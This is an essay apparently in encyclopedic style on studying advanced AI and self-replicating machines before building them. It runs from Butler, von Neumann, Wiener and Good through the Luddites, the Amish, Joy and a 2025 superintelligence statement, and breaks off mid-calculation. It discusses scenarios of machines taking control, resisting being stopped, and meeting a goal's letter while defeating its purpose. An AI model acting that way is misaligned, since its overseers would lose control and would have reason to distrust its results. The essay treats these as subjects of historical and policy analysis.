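# Studying the consequences of advanced machine intelligence and self-replicating systems before building them

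## What is being asked, and where the question came from

Prior study of a technology means investigating its consequences before a stated stage of building, while the results can still change what people build or whether they build it. Engineers do this for dams and drug companies do it for medicines, usually because the law requires it. Since the 1940s, some mathematicians, engineers and, later, biologists have asked for the same study of machines that think at least as well as people, and of machines or organisms that copy themselves. Several of them were among the people best able to build such things. They wanted to know whether a builder has a duty to work out beforehand what the system will do and what people will do with it, and how much of that anyone can find out in advance.

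### What the words mean

Machine intelligence is the ability of a machine to do work that needs learning, planning or judgement. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, the mathematician Norbert Wiener (1960) described an early example, a checkers program that used past games to adjust the weight it gave to each feature of a position. After 10 to 20 hours of play, it could beat the person who had programmed it. "Advanced" machine intelligence means performance at or above the human level over a wide range of tasks, far wider than the checkers program's.

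A self-replicating system is a machine, program or organism that can make working copies of itself, which can in turn copy themselves. A factory that makes robots is therefore self-replicating only if those robots can build more such factories. A bacterium is a familiar example. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004) describes a mechanical one, a lunar factory that a NASA team designed on paper in 1980.

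Automation is broader than either, since it means handing human work or decisions to machines, whether or not the machines are intelligent. In a passage of *Cybernetics* reprinted as *The Dilemma of a Scientist in the Age of Cybernetics*, Wiener (1948) pictured the computer as the "central nervous system" of an automatic plant, taking readings from photoelectric cells and thermometers and driving the motors. Such a plant could replace everyone on the shop floor without learning anything.

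Technical consequences are what the system itself may do, including failure, unintended behaviour, spread and resistance to being stopped. Wiener's example was a bottle factory programmed for maximum output, which goes on making bottles until the unsold stock bankrupts its owner. Social consequences are what people and institutions will do or suffer because the system exists. The statistician I. J. Good (1962), in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, expected intelligent machines to design robots so efficient that they would cause unemployment. Those robots might all work perfectly, so tests on the machines alone would miss the problem, and a study that covers only technical consequences is incomplete.

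### Before which stage?

"Before building" sounds like one moment. An AI model or an artificial organism arrives by steps, though, and a study could come ahead of any of them:

1. The idea. Nothing exists except an argument that the thing is possible.
2. The design. There are drawings, code or a gene sequence, specific enough for someone to find faults in.
3. The first working system. For an AI model this means the training run, the long computation in which the model acquires its abilities from data. The designers choose the data and the method, and then find out what they have made.
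4. Internal use. The builders put the system to work on their own premises.
5. Release. Customers can use it, or anyone can.
6. Wide adoption. Firms, armies and ordinary jobs have come to depend on it.

People who seem to disagree about prior study often mean study before different steps. An engineer might say that nobody can study a machine before a working one exists, while a critic says that nobody should release a machine without studying it. Both could accept a policy of building one, containing it, and examining it before deciding whether to release it. They would disagree only if the critic thinks the machine is already dangerous while contained.

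That last possibility is hard to dismiss for these two technologies, because both can upset the order of the list. A company can choose not to sell a new car engine, but a self-replicating organism that escapes from a laboratory can go from first working system to something like wide adoption without anyone deciding to release it. A machine that is good at designing machines could return to the design stage without its builders. Neither possibility was obvious when people first began to worry about machines, and about a century passed before anyone argued for them with any precision.

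### From Butler to Good

In 1863, four years after Darwin's *Origin of Species*, the novelist Samuel Butler discussed both machine intelligence and machine reproduction in *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter to a New Zealand newspaper. He described machines as a new kingdom of life in which people select for usefulness, as nature selects among animals. He compared the development of watches from the bulky clocks of the thirteenth century to the replacement of large early vertebrates by smaller, better organised ones. He thought that people were creating their own successors. He also noticed that machines already helped to make other machines, but he expected people to control their reproduction until machines acquired reproductive organs of a kind he could hardly conceive.

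Butler returned to the theme in his novel *Erewhon* (1872). According to *The Next Evolution*, a chapter in a history of ideas about self-replicating machines, he likens machines in the novel to parasites that benefit from people's unwitting help, and imagines people growing weaker in the machines' care. Most of the early writers the chapter covers thought the evolution of ever more intelligent machines was inevitable. Only the Czech playwright Karel Čapek gave much thought to people controlling how robots reproduce. Butler and the British scientist J. D. Bernal believed that control would probably mean giving up technological development altogether. That view leaves little room for people to study a particular machine and then decide whether to build it.

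The mathematician John von Neumann worked out on paper a design for a self-reproducing machine, something Butler could hardly conceive. He explained it in lectures at Illinois in December 1949, which were published in *Theory of Self-Reproducing Automata* (1966). He began with the puzzle of how living things reproduce without getting simpler, and how some have become far more elaborate over evolutionary time. A machine tool is more complicated than the parts it makes, and a machine that builds another must apparently contain a full description of the other as well as rules for putting it together, so each generation would seem to have to be simpler than the last.

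His solution was a machine that floats among an unlimited supply of simple parts of about a dozen kinds, including girders, switches, "muscles" that contract, and devices that weld and cut. The machine has three components. The constructor, A, takes a coded description of any machine X, written φ(X), and builds X from the loose parts, using up the description. The copier, B, duplicates a description. The control unit, C, has B copy φ(X), has A build X from one of the copies, then attaches the remaining copy to the new machine and releases them together. So A + B + C, supplied with φ(X), produces X + φ(X).

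Since X can be any machine, let it be A + B + C. Then

(A + B + C) + φ(A + B + C) produces (A + B + C) + φ(A + B + C),

and the machine has reproduced. If B makes three copies of the description instead of two, the parent keeps one and can do it again. There is no circle in the reasoning, because the definitions of A, B and C hold for every X and come before the choice of this particular one. The description does two jobs, serving as instructions for A and as a thing that B copies without interpreting it. *From Idea to Reality*, another chapter of the same history, compares the whole to a Lego kit whose manual is also made of Lego, and which can read, carry out and copy the manual.

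Two results bear more directly on consequences. If a designer adds any extra device D to both the machine and its description, the offspring will carry D too, so a self-replicating machine can do work other than copying itself. Such machines can also evolve, because if a random error changes the part of the description that covers D, later generations inherit the change. Errors in the parts that cover A, B or C mostly leave the offspring sterile. Von Neumann also believed that machines below a certain size, which he guessed at millions of parts, can make only machines simpler than themselves, while larger ones can make machines as complex as themselves or more so, a process that "can become explosive".

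This proved that such a machine is possible in principle. Von Neumann left fuel and energy aside, and said that by taking the parts for granted he had thrown out half the problem, perhaps the more important half. He later redesigned the machine as a pattern on a grid, with one machine and its description taking up roughly 200,000 cells. The first computer version, which was simplified, came in 1995. Much cruder replicators were easier to make. In 1953 Nils Aall Barricelli, a visitor to von Neumann's group at Princeton, ran a program in which numbers copied themselves along a strip of memory, mutated and formed cooperating clusters. In a later series of runs, the clusters also competed at a simple game, and at least one run produced a parasite that stopped its hosts from improving.

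Von Neumann's proof doesn't show what a replicator would do outside its sea of spare parts. *The Next Evolution* points out that replication always involves both a structure and its surroundings. The more of the work the surroundings do, the simpler the replicator can be. To predict how far a given replicator will spread, one therefore has to study its surroundings as well as the replicator itself.

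Wiener came to the question through a concern with scientists' responsibility. He had founded cybernetics, the science of control and communication in animals and machines. In January 1947 the *Atlantic Monthly* printed a letter of his under the title "A Scientist Rebels", as Triclot (2006) recounts in *Norbert Wiener's politics and the history of cybernetics*. He had refused to give another scientist information on guided missiles. Wiener (1947) wrote that, after Hiroshima and Nagasaki, providing scientific information is "not a necessarily innocent act". In *Pure Science*, the Trotskyist writer James Fenwick (1947) called the refusal honourable but of limited utility, as Wiener himself recognised. The objection that one scientist's refusal does not stop a programme has recurred in discussions of the subject ever since.

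Wiener then turned to factory automation. In August 1949 he wrote to Walter Reuther, president of the American car workers' union (UAW), that automatic machinery would have social consequences so great that he had tried repeatedly to raise them. According to Time's *Come the Revolution*, he told managers at a dinner that automatic factories might come into use too quickly, which the magazine already called his "standard warning". By 1964, in the preface to *God and Golem, Inc.*, he described unemployment from automation, which he had asked people to think about beforehand, as "no longer conjectural".

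The most influential early argument about machine intelligence came from Good, who had broken German codes with the computing pioneer Alan Turing during the war. Muehlhauser (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, a timeline of early ideas, quotes Turing in 1951 saying he expected thinking machines to outstrip human powers before long and at some stage to take control, and traces a version of Good's idea to 1959. The version usually cited is from Good (1965). *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass the cleverest human at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design a better machine, which could design a better one still, and this "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would be the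 last invention people ever need to make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

Good answered two objections. B. V. Bowden had said on British television that there was no point in building a machine with a man's intelligence when the usual method of making human brains is easier. Good replied that if a machine could reach the ordinary human level, a machine at twice the price would probably reach ultraintelligence, but he gave no calculation. The other objection was that a machine might refuse to design its own replacement. Good answered that it could improve itself bit by bit instead.

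One of the volume's editors raised a better objection in a note at the end of Good's 1962 essay. Some scientific problems (the editor's example was psychical research) might be so hard that even a very good artificial intelligence would need a very long time to make headway on them. If designing better minds is that hard, a machine could meet Good's definition and the explosion could still be slow. The definition guarantees that the machine is a better designer than any person, but an explosion also requires each improvement to make the next one come sooner, which the definition does not guarantee. Good considered that machine intelligence might have a ceiling, but thought it "odds on" that none existed.

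Good's predicted dates were too early. In 1962 he guessed 1978, and in 1965 he thought it more probable than not that someone would build the machine before the century ended. He was more careful about its value. He took an estimate that the economist J. M. Keynes had been worth at least 100,000 million pounds to the world, and suggested that the machine would be worth a million times as much, a "megakeynes". But he added that "the sign is uncertain", since the machine might give humanity a good chance of surviving indefinitely or might make humanity redundant. The paper nonetheless opens by saying that human survival depends on building such a machine early. In a 1998 biographical note, Good wrote that he now suspected "survival" should read "extinction", because international competition would keep people from preventing a takeover by the machines. Barrat found the note among Good's papers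 and describes it in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*.

### Four answers

When Good reversed his position, he seems to have kept the argument and changed only the advice. If an intelligence explosion is possible, whether to hurry or stop depends on whether one expects to control the result. People who take the question seriously have given four different answers, but each means little until they say which stage of development it applies to. For example, a laboratory can build and learn as it goes and still insist on a full study before release.

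One answer is to build the systems and learn from using them. Good took a similar approach in 1965. He expected designers to proceed by successive approximation, speculating heavily at first and correcting their ideas by experiment, and he hoped the finished machine would explain how to control it. Most technology has developed in roughly this way, which works as long as people survive the early mistakes and can undo them.

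Others would study the systems while building them. Wiener took this position in 1960, when he argued that understanding of a machine should develop "pari passu" (in step) with its performance. This differs from learning by use only if the study can delay construction when understanding falls behind. A research team that publishes its worries while construction continues at the same speed has not met Wiener's condition.

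Studying first and then deciding is a stronger demand. Developers must pause at a named stage until the study is done, and only then is it decided whether they continue. Someone must have the authority to say when the study is sufficient and to act on it. The approach also assumes that people can learn enough from theory, models and smaller, related machines, which is a large assumption for systems whose abilities emerge only in training.

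The remaining answer is not to build. Butler's letter ends with the extreme version of this answer, a call to destroy every machine of every sort. A person can also refuse one kind of machine and welcome the rest, either after a study or from the start. Either way, refusing works only if everyone else who could build the machine also refuses, and by 1998 Good had stopped believing that they would.

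## How studying first differs from rejecting automation

A critic who wants to study a machine before anyone builds it and a critic who never wants such a machine built will both tell its builder to stop now. Builders often call both of them Luddites. The two critics disagree only about what should happen once people know more.

People who ask for prior study want to pause one system at a particular stage until the study is done, and they accept in advance that the result may favour building it. People who reject automation continue to oppose it whatever anyone learns about a particular machine.

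People who reject automation would decide against building a system whatever a study of it found. People who want study first would build it given some findings but not others, and they want construction to wait until the evidence is in. Others would build it whatever the study found. Thomas Paine came close to this last position when he wrote that "every machine for the abridgment of labor is a blessing" (quoted in Project Syndicate, 2014). Committed opponents and committed builders may use a study to persuade other people, but they don't need one to make their own decision.

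### Four tests

Few people announce their d(e), so others have to work it out from what they say and do. Four questions help:

1. Could a finding change the decision? If the honest answer is that nothing could, the person rejects the machine (or, in a builder's case, has already approved it). Someone who wants study can name an experiment, a measurement or an argument that would matter.
2. Is there a stated condition for going ahead? A person may be open to persuasion and still never say what would persuade them. Once they state a condition, other people can check whether builders have met it.
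3. Is the target one system or property, or machines as such? A research team can study a particular AI model, or the ability to self-replicate. Nobody can carry out a study of "machines" that would settle whether to have them.
4. Is the objection to the consequences, or to delegation itself? Evidence can bear on a prediction that machines will cause unemployment. It has much less to offer someone who thinks it wrong for a machine to sentence a prisoner, however good its sentences are.

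In simple cases all four answers point the same way. Most of the well-known cases are not simple.

### Butler and the Luddites

Samuel Butler's letter of 1863 comes about as close to pure rejection as anyone has. In its closing lines, which TechSpot reprints, he called for the destruction of all machines, without exception, and a return to "the primeval condition of the race". He argued that if people thought this was impossible, it only proved how far they were already enslaved. Yet he rejected machines because of a consequence he foresaw, the subjection of humanity, so objecting to consequences does not by itself make someone a supporter of study.

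Butler wrote under a pen name and may have been partly ironic, according to Integral World, a philosophy site. In his novel *Erewhon*, the inhabitants partly carry out the programme by destroying every machine invented in the previous 271 years. They settle on that figure after years of wrangling over whether to spare a mangle that washerwomen use. The episode is a joke, but anyone who condemned all machines in earnest would also have to decide what counts as a machine, and so would end up examining particular ones.

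The Luddites, English textile workers who broke machinery between 1811 and 1817, were not all opposed to machines, despite what their name has come to mean. The historian Eric Hobsbawm (1952), in *The machine breakers*, argued that much machine-wrecking had nothing to do with hostility to machines. Textile workers were scattered across villages and had no strike funds, so they could hardly enforce a stoppage by ordinary means and instead destroyed whatever would hurt the employer most. In three months of 1802 the shearmen of Wiltshire, who finished woollen cloth, burned hayricks, barns and kennels, cut down trees and destroyed loads of cloth, as well as attacking mills. Hobsbawm called the method "collective bargaining by riot", and applied the term to the Luddites of Nottinghamshire, Leicestershire and Derbyshire because they attacked both old and new machinery to win concessions on wages.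 Parliament had banned trade unions in 1799. Macmillan's *The English Luddites and Machine Breaking*, a textbook account, lists minimum wages and limits on unapprenticed labour among the Luddites' demands.

Hobsbawm accepted that many workers did oppose labour-saving machines, and noted that the economist David Ricardo thought they had good reason to. But he found that workers opposed some machines and accepted others. In Lancashire in 1778–80, a generation before the Luddites, rioters spared spinning jennies of 24 spindles or fewer and destroyed the larger ones, which were suitable only for factories. Printers seem to have made little trouble over power presses after 1815. Coalminers, who had a reputation for riot, accepted blasting with explosives because it did not change the position of the men at the coal face.

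The machine-breakers objected to particular machines because of particular consequences, and they would stop if their terms were met. But they were not asking for anyone to study the machines first. An employer could have satisfied the Luddites by paying the old rate, without anyone learning anything new about stocking frames. The four tests do not distinguish a condition about terms of work, like theirs, from a condition about knowledge.

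One of Hobsbawm's observations supports studying consequences early, though he doesn't use it that way. Employers mostly brought in machines when trade was good, jobs were plentiful and opposition was weak. By the time hardship returned, new workers were already running the machines and the displaced workers had lost their power to bargain.

### Wiener's two refusals

Norbert Wiener refused to help with guided missiles in 1947 and with factory automation in 1949, and he meant something different each time.

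No finding would have changed Wiener's refusal to cooperate on missiles. In his 1947 letter, *A Scientist Rebels*, he wrote that they could only kill foreign civilians indiscriminately, and that he could not conceive of a situation in which they would do anything else. He named no condition for cooperating. He also said that he would not publish any future work that might do damage in the hands of irresponsible militarists. The same month, he cancelled a talk at a conference on calculating machines because the military had paid for it, according to Strand, in *The ‘Rebellious Scientist’ Who Inspired Kurt Vonnegut*. In all this, one man was giving up one kind of work. He did not favor secrecy in general. In the same letter, he warned that continuing wartime limits on communication between scientists in peacetime would make scientists irresponsible and eventually kill science.

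A large corporation asked Wiener whether it should start making automatic control mechanisms. Wiener told the union president Walter Reuther that he had no doubt about the technical advice, which was to build a cheap, small, fast computer and use it to run automatic plants of the kind he had described in *Cybernetics*. That would lead to the factory without employees. He guessed that unemployment would become critical within ten or twenty years, or within two if a war sped up the change. He turned the company down unconditionally.

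He then offered the same ideas to the union. It could help make the machines and secure the profits for labour, or it could try to suppress the ideas, and he would support either policy without payment. If the union was not interested, he would probably look for a company with an honest labour policy, though he knew of none that was both trustworthy and strong enough to keep control of the results.

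The test about findings has to include findings about owners, employers and governments, because social consequences depend on them. If only findings about the machine counted, Wiener would be wrongly classed as someone who rejected automation, even though he was offering to help build it. He already knew what the machine would do, but a different owner would have changed his decision. He made the same point in *The Machine Age* (1949), an article that the *New York Times* invited and never printed. In a passage that Beyond THC quotes, he predicted an industrial revolution of "unmitigated cruelty" if people combined the new machines with the value that factories then placed on workers.

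Wiener's offer to support suppression is harder to reconcile with the rest of what he wrote. In *Cybernetics*, he had written that scientists could not suppress these developments, since anyone who tried would only leave them to the most irresponsible engineers. The best scientists could do was to inform the public and keep their own work to fields far from war and exploitation, such as physiology and psychology. Perhaps he thought a large union could manage what a single scientist could not. He gave Reuther no reason to expect success, and warned him that other people would arrive at the same ideas.

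### Trying a device before allowing it

Jameson Wetmore, an engineer turned social researcher who has studied the Amish, told Quartz that they have no rule against new inventions. The Amish, a Christian group of more than 300,000 people in the United States and Canada, travel by horse and buggy, and outsiders often assume that they reject modern technology. A member who gets tired of his axe, for example, can start using a chainsaw. His neighbours may give him stern looks, but nobody stops him. The local district meets every six months, and the members discuss whether they want chainsaws. According to Wetmore's *Amish Technology* (2007), a technology must reinforce their tradition, culture and religion, as well as conform to them.

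Amish decisions about technology change with experience. Amish households in Lancaster County, Pennsylvania, installed telephones in the early 1900s. They disconnected them together in 1910 after gossip on the lines led to a series of quarrels, as the historian Steven Nolt recounts in *You hold the whole world in your hand*. Families later put up shared telephone booths at the ends of their lanes. Some Amish also got credit cards, apparently for business at first. The Technium's *Amish Hackers* describes how members overspent and relatives had to help them out of debt, and how the elders ruled against the cards after a trial period.

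Nolt says the burden of proof is always on change, whereas The Technium describes early adopters who may use a device until it proves harmful, provided they are ready to give it up. Both accounts can be true, because Nolt adds that the formal discussions mostly reaffirm old customs, which leaves plenty of room to experiment with things no custom covers yet.

The Amish are more open to some technologies than to others. Wetmore said that a community which accepts the car or the television is no longer Amish. Even for these, the reason the Amish give is partly a consequence they have observed. When Wetmore asked one man why they did without cars, the man told him to look at what cars had done to his own society, and asked whether he knew his neighbours' names, which Wetmore did not. But the Amish also keep some old technologies because these set them apart from everyone else, according to Peaceful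 Societies, a university site that summarises Wetmore's study. If they use buggies partly to be different, evidence that cars are harmless would give them little reason to switch.

The Amish practice is a seriously limited model for studying advanced machines because the Amish evaluate a device before adopting it, but long after somebody else has built it. "The Amish use us as an experiment," Wetmore said. If every country adopted a technology at once, none could first watch its effects on a neighbour. The Amish can also reverse a decision, since a household that regrets a telephone can disconnect it. A self-replicating organism loose in the environment can't be disconnected, and it might also be impossible to disconnect a machine that resists being switched off. According to The Technium, the wider society probably couldn't copy the method even for ordinary gadgets, because it is good at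 trying things and bad at giving them up as a group.

### Reasons for refusing on principle

In the 1960s, Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, wrote ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist by turning a person's typed remarks into questions. He was disturbed that people confided in it and that some psychiatrists looked forward to automated therapy. In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), he argued that computers ought not to do certain things even if they can. He objected above all to replacing people with computers in work that involves respect, understanding or love, however well the computers performed.

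Weizenbaum objected to delegating certain tasks to computers at all, but he did not object to computers as such. He also described a separate group of projects, whose side effects are irreversible and cannot be entirely foreseen. He thought developers should avoid these projects, or at least not start them without careful forethought, and should drop them if they meet no pressing need. This position is close to a demand for prior study.

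Weizenbaum also wrote that since nobody now knows how to make computers wise, nobody ought now to give them tasks that demand wisdom. He thought that human wisdom comes from living a human life, which a computer will never do. On his view, then, the objection is permanent, even though the word "now" suggests that engineers might one day overcome it.

The best argument for refusals like his is based on what the person affected may be owed. A prisoner may be owed a judge who understands what prison is, and a machine's record of accuracy doesn't show that it has this understanding. Most people already think this way about voting. They would not let a machine cast their vote, even if it predicted their choice perfectly, and they would not expect a study to change their minds. Some religious people also value limits in themselves. An Amish bishop explained to Nolt that "we are more bound to human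 limits". A farmer has to stop when the horse gets tired, and the bishop did not consider this a drawback.

People who study machines one at a time may approve each of them and arrive at a society that nobody would have chosen. Nolt's example is mains electricity. The Amish he describes think that once every room has a socket, they have already decided to accept the next device, though they do not think electricity itself is wrong. People studying machines may also measure the wrong things. Wiener complained in 1948 about those who assessed automation by the money it saved. Someone who has handed over most decisions to machines may also get worse at judging whether that was wise.

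These last arguments are predictions, so evidence can count for or against them, and they support broader studies at least as much as they support refusal. But a person can accept every finding about a machine and still consistently hold the claims about prisoners and human limits. Those claims apply only to some kinds of automation, since a prisoner's right to a human judge is no reason to keep robots from welding cars. Refusal also has drawbacks for people who never agreed to it. As Wetmore pointed out, Amish people who get cancer use the latest treatments, which exist because other people took risks that the Amish declined. A community may accept a shorter life expectancy for its own members on principle, but it would need a further argument to impose one on its neighbours.

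### Joy's relinquishment

In 2000 Bill Joy, a cofounder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, argued in *Wired* for "relinquishment", which meant limiting development of the most dangerous technologies by limiting the pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge. The inventor Ray Kurzweil (2000), replying in *Promise and Peril*, took this to mean giving up research on self-replicating technologies such as nanobots, robots of microscopic size. Joy was worried about genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics because their products might copy themselves, so the harm from a single accident or attack might have no natural limit. Nuclear weapons had needed rare materials and government laboratories, while companies were developing the new technologies for profit. Joy concluded that defences would be unworkable, or as dangerous as the things they were meant to stop. He saw an encouraging precedent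 in the American decision to give up biological weapons, which the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 extended to other countries.

Joy objected to self-replication, which he thought might cause human extinction, rather than to machines in general. He designed software for a living and expected to keep doing so, and he thought that rice engineered to contain vitamin A was probably a good thing if its developers took proper care.

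Joy gave no condition for resuming the work he wanted to relinquish. Since he wanted to limit knowledge as well as products, his policy would also make it harder for anyone to discover that he was wrong. The main practical difference between relinquishment and studying first is that a halt for study stops construction but lets research on the dangers continue, while relinquishment could stop some of that research too. Joy wanted to limit research because a scientist who learns exactly how a replicator would spread may also have learned much of how to make one.

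The early replies focused on whether relinquishment was possible. Kurzweil thought the technologies were inevitable and recommended ethical guidelines and responsible oversight. In *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future*, a founder of the futurist magazine *Extropy* called global relinquishment "obviously unrealistic". The nanotechnology theorist Eric Drexler favoured developing safeguards. None of this shows that relinquishment would be wrong if countries could agree on it and check that everyone complied.

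### The Statement on Superintelligence

On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from AI, published a statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) gives the full text. The prohibition would stay in place until scientists broadly agree that the work "will be done safely and controllably" and it has "strong public buy-in". The institute later reported 134,015 signatures.

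This is worded as a conditional halt. It covers only AI at one level of ability and sets two conditions for lifting the halt. The signatories describe it differently. The computer scientist Stuart Russell said it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a requirement for adequate safety measures. Another signatory, writing in Asia Times, called it an "unequivocal call for a global ban" and contrasted it with a temporary pause. The wording partly supports both descriptions. The prohibition can end, as Russell implied, but it has no expiry date and stays in force if nobody learns anything.

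Some of the signatories seem to disagree about whether research could ever justify building superintelligence. Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern AI, said that scientists must determine how to design systems that are fundamentally incapable of harming people, which is a programme of research. The actor Stephen Fry said that superintelligence would "by definition" be a power that people could not understand or control. If that is true by definition, no research could ever meet the first condition, and Fry's view is an unconditional objection even though the statement he signed is conditional. The historian Yuval Noah Harari called superintelligence completely unnecessary, which is a separate reason for never building it and would still apply if it were proved safe.

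Requiring public buy-in raises the same difficulty as the Luddites' terms. It is a condition about consent, so the prohibition could still stand after scientists agreed that a system was safe. There is a good argument for including it, since the people who would bear the risk have a claim to be asked. The institute published an American poll in which 64% of respondents wanted no superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable. But the statement gives no numerical threshold for the buy-in or the scientific consensus, and it doesn't name who would decide when either has been reached.

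Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2026), work out what such a prohibition would involve. They propose an agreement led by the United States and China, with limits on the amount of computation that developers may use to train a model:

| Computation used in training (arithmetic operations) | Rule |
|---|---|
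| Below 10²² | No approval or monitoring |
| Between 10²² and 10²⁴ | Approval and monitoring required |
| Above 10²⁴ | Prohibited |

The upper limit is lower than the computation used to train some models that already existed when the authors wrote, including DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that they estimate took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations. They chose a low limit because nobody knows how much training produces dangerous abilities. People could keep using existing AI. To check compliance, inspectors would track AI chips, and nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 high-end chips outside a monitored facility. The halt might last for decades, and the authors acknowledge that it would mean giving up some beneficial AI.

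They would also restrict research on better training methods, because otherwise developers could build more capable systems with the same computation. A conditional halt with a plan for enforcement therefore includes some of the limits on knowledge that Joy proposed. The restrictions would have to leave room for the safety research needed to lift the halt.

### From rejection to unconditional building

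The cases fit on one scale, from the most restrictive position to the least. Several people appear on it for only one of their views.

| Case | Could a finding change the decision? | Condition for going ahead | Target | Position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Butler's letter | No | None | All machines | Rejection |
| Weizenbaum on judges and therapists | No | None that a computer could meet | Certain tasks | Rejection, for those tasks |
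| Wiener on missiles | No | None | One kind of weapon | Relinquishment |
| Joy | Possibly | None stated | Self-replicating technologies | Relinquishment |
| Statement on Superintelligence | Yes, by its wording | Scientific consensus and public buy-in | One level of ability | Conditional halt |
| Wiener on factories | Yes, about the owners | Owners whom labour can trust | Automation under the existing owners | Conditional halt |
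| Luddites | Yes, about work and wages | Customary pay and terms | Particular machines and employers | Conditional, by bargaining |
| Amish, for most devices | Yes, after a trial | Benefit to the community | One device at a time | Trial, then a decision |
| Paine | No | None needed | All labour-saving machines | Unconditional building |

Some biologists have proposed a conditional halt on mirror bacteria, which are cells built from mirror-image molecules. They advise against making these cells unless new evidence shows that they would be safe. Most of the 2026 calls to slow AI development are slightly less restrictive, since they would not stop the work.

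Weizenbaum is the hardest to place because his objections to delegation resemble a rejection of automation, but his choice of targets doesn't. Joy's position is unclear because he didn't say whether he would have lifted his limits if somebody had found a reliable defence. For the Statement, the answer depends on the signatory. The tests also rely on the conditions people state, which may be pretences. Critics of prior study have suspected pretence on both sides.

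### Is endless study just rejection?

Someone who dislikes a technology but can't win the argument against it can always ask for another study. Something will always remain unexamined, and the person asking usually loses nothing by waiting. If a builder hears that the halt might last for decades and will end when an unspecified number of scientists agree, the builder has some reason to think it will never end.

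A halt may be an honest attempt to study first, even if it lasts thirty years, as long as people can check the condition for ending it and someone is working to meet that condition. Even a six-month delay is a pretence if the person demanding it has already decided to ask for six more. The builder can reasonably demand a description of the evidence that would be enough to end the halt, with enough detail for someone to go and look for it. "Proof that no harm will ever occur" fails this test because nobody could supply such proof, even for a bicycle.

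Deadlines help, but somebody has to decide beforehand what happens if the study has found nothing useful by then. If building goes ahead automatically, the builder gains by withholding access and money from the researchers, and opponents gain by doing the same if the halt continues automatically. It therefore matters who has the burden of proof and whether they have the means to meet it. The Amish put the burden on those who want change and still accept new things, because each district returns to the question every six months and its members can see the device at work. For a system that nobody could recall, allowing building to start at the deadline even though the study had found nothing useful would defeat the purpose of studying it. In that case the deadline should trigger a review, in which the people who want to continue the halt explain what they have learned and what they still need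 to know.

### Is study just a ritual?

Other critics think that prior study favours the builders. A company that has decided to build a machine can commission a study, choose its questions, and then cite it as evidence of responsibility, all without falsifying anything. The corporation that consulted Wiener asked whether it should go into control mechanisms, and the technical answer was plainly yes. Wiener expected unemployment to result, but a consultant less troubled by that could have left it out and still answered the technical question accurately.

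One way to test whether a project is really studying consequences first is to ask the people in charge, preferably before the work starts, what result would stop it. If they can't name one, or they name one that the study has no chance of producing, they are not carrying out prior study, because the result can't change what they do. It also helps to know who would give the order to stop and what they would lose by giving it. A safety team that can only advise a chief executive with a launch date is in a weaker position than the Lancaster County Amish, who themselves gave up the telephones in their own houses.

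A long run of approvals doesn't prove that a process is a formality, since the builders may have submitted only safe machines. People can use even a sincere study to justify more than it covered. Engineers might show that a robot never injures anyone, and its owner might then cite their report in an argument about jobs, which they never examined. The engineers can make this harder by listing, at the front of the report, the consequences they left out.

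## Why builders are said to owe this study

Wiener gave an early and detailed answer to who should study a machine before it is built, and why they owe that to anyone, in a lecture to the American Association for the Advancement of Science in December 1959. The lecture, which *Science* printed the following May, was mainly about learning machines. Wiener thought the public was relying on a false comfort about them.

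### Wiener's argument

The comfort was the belief that nothing can come out of a machine that its makers have not put in. People inferred from it that a machine always stays subject to its makers, who can step in and change its course whenever they like. Wiener rejected both the belief and the inference. His argument has three premises and two conclusions:

1. Learning machines find strategies that their makers did not foresee.
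2. Machines act faster than people can understand what they are doing.
3. To correct a machine in time, people need information about what it is doing as well as a way to stop it.
4. So if a machine's action is too fast and too final to interrupt, its purpose must be right before it starts.
5. People's understanding of their machines must also grow in step with the machines' performance.

His evidence for unforeseen strategies came from checkers. A simple program scores each legal move by adding up factors such as pieces won and freedom to move, each with a fixed weight, and plays the move with the highest score. An opponent who finds a trick that beats this program can use it again. A learning program adjusts its weights based on past games, so the old trick may fail.

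Arthur Samuel of IBM, who wrote the program, put the time it needed to overtake him at 8 or 10 hours of machine play in *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers*, less than Wiener's 10 to 20 hours. He had given it the rules, a sense of direction and an incomplete list of factors that might matter, without knowing how much each factor counted or even whether it helped or hurt.

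The premise about speed doesn't require a machine to be cleverer than people. Wiener was willing to grant that people could eventually understand any machine, but they might do so long after it had finished its task, when criticism was no longer useful. He compared this to driving a car, which may hit a wall before the driver reacts to seeing it.

Wiener used a disease to explain the need for information. A patient with locomotor ataxia may have sound muscles and motor nerves, but he can't stand up because he gets no signals about where his legs are. An operator who has a working off switch but doesn't know what the machine is doing is in a similar position. The owner of the bottle factory in Wiener's example could have halted it at any time, but he went bankrupt because he learned six months too late that he needed to.

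He uses the war game to show why a machine's purpose has to be right from the start. Nobody could train a machine on real nuclear wars, since enough of them to learn from would probably leave no one alive, so it would have to learn from a game with rules for scoring a victory. If those rules differed from what the country actually wanted, the machine might score a victory even if everything else was lost, including the country itself.

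Wiener's *God and Golem, Inc*, finished in 1963, compares such machines to the magic in W. W. Jacobs's story "The Monkey's Paw", in which a couple wish for £200 and receive it as compensation for their son's death. A test he proposed in the book for a pair of translation programs is another example, though he may not have meant it as one. The programs would translate an English text into Danish and back, and the result would be checked against the original. Two programs that left every word in English would pass perfectly, though Wiener knew that passing wasn't sufficient.

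### How much can happen before anyone responds

Wiener gave no figures for delay, but the arithmetic is short. Suppose that the copies of a program, or the actions it takes each hour, double in number every d hours, and that people need t hours to notice. In that time the number doubles t/d times, so it grows by a factor of

2^(t/d).

Take a fault that goes unnoticed over a long weekend of 72 hours, starting with one copy.

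- If the copies double every 24 hours, the factor is 2^(72/24) = 2³ = 8. Someone could find and delete eight copies in an afternoon.
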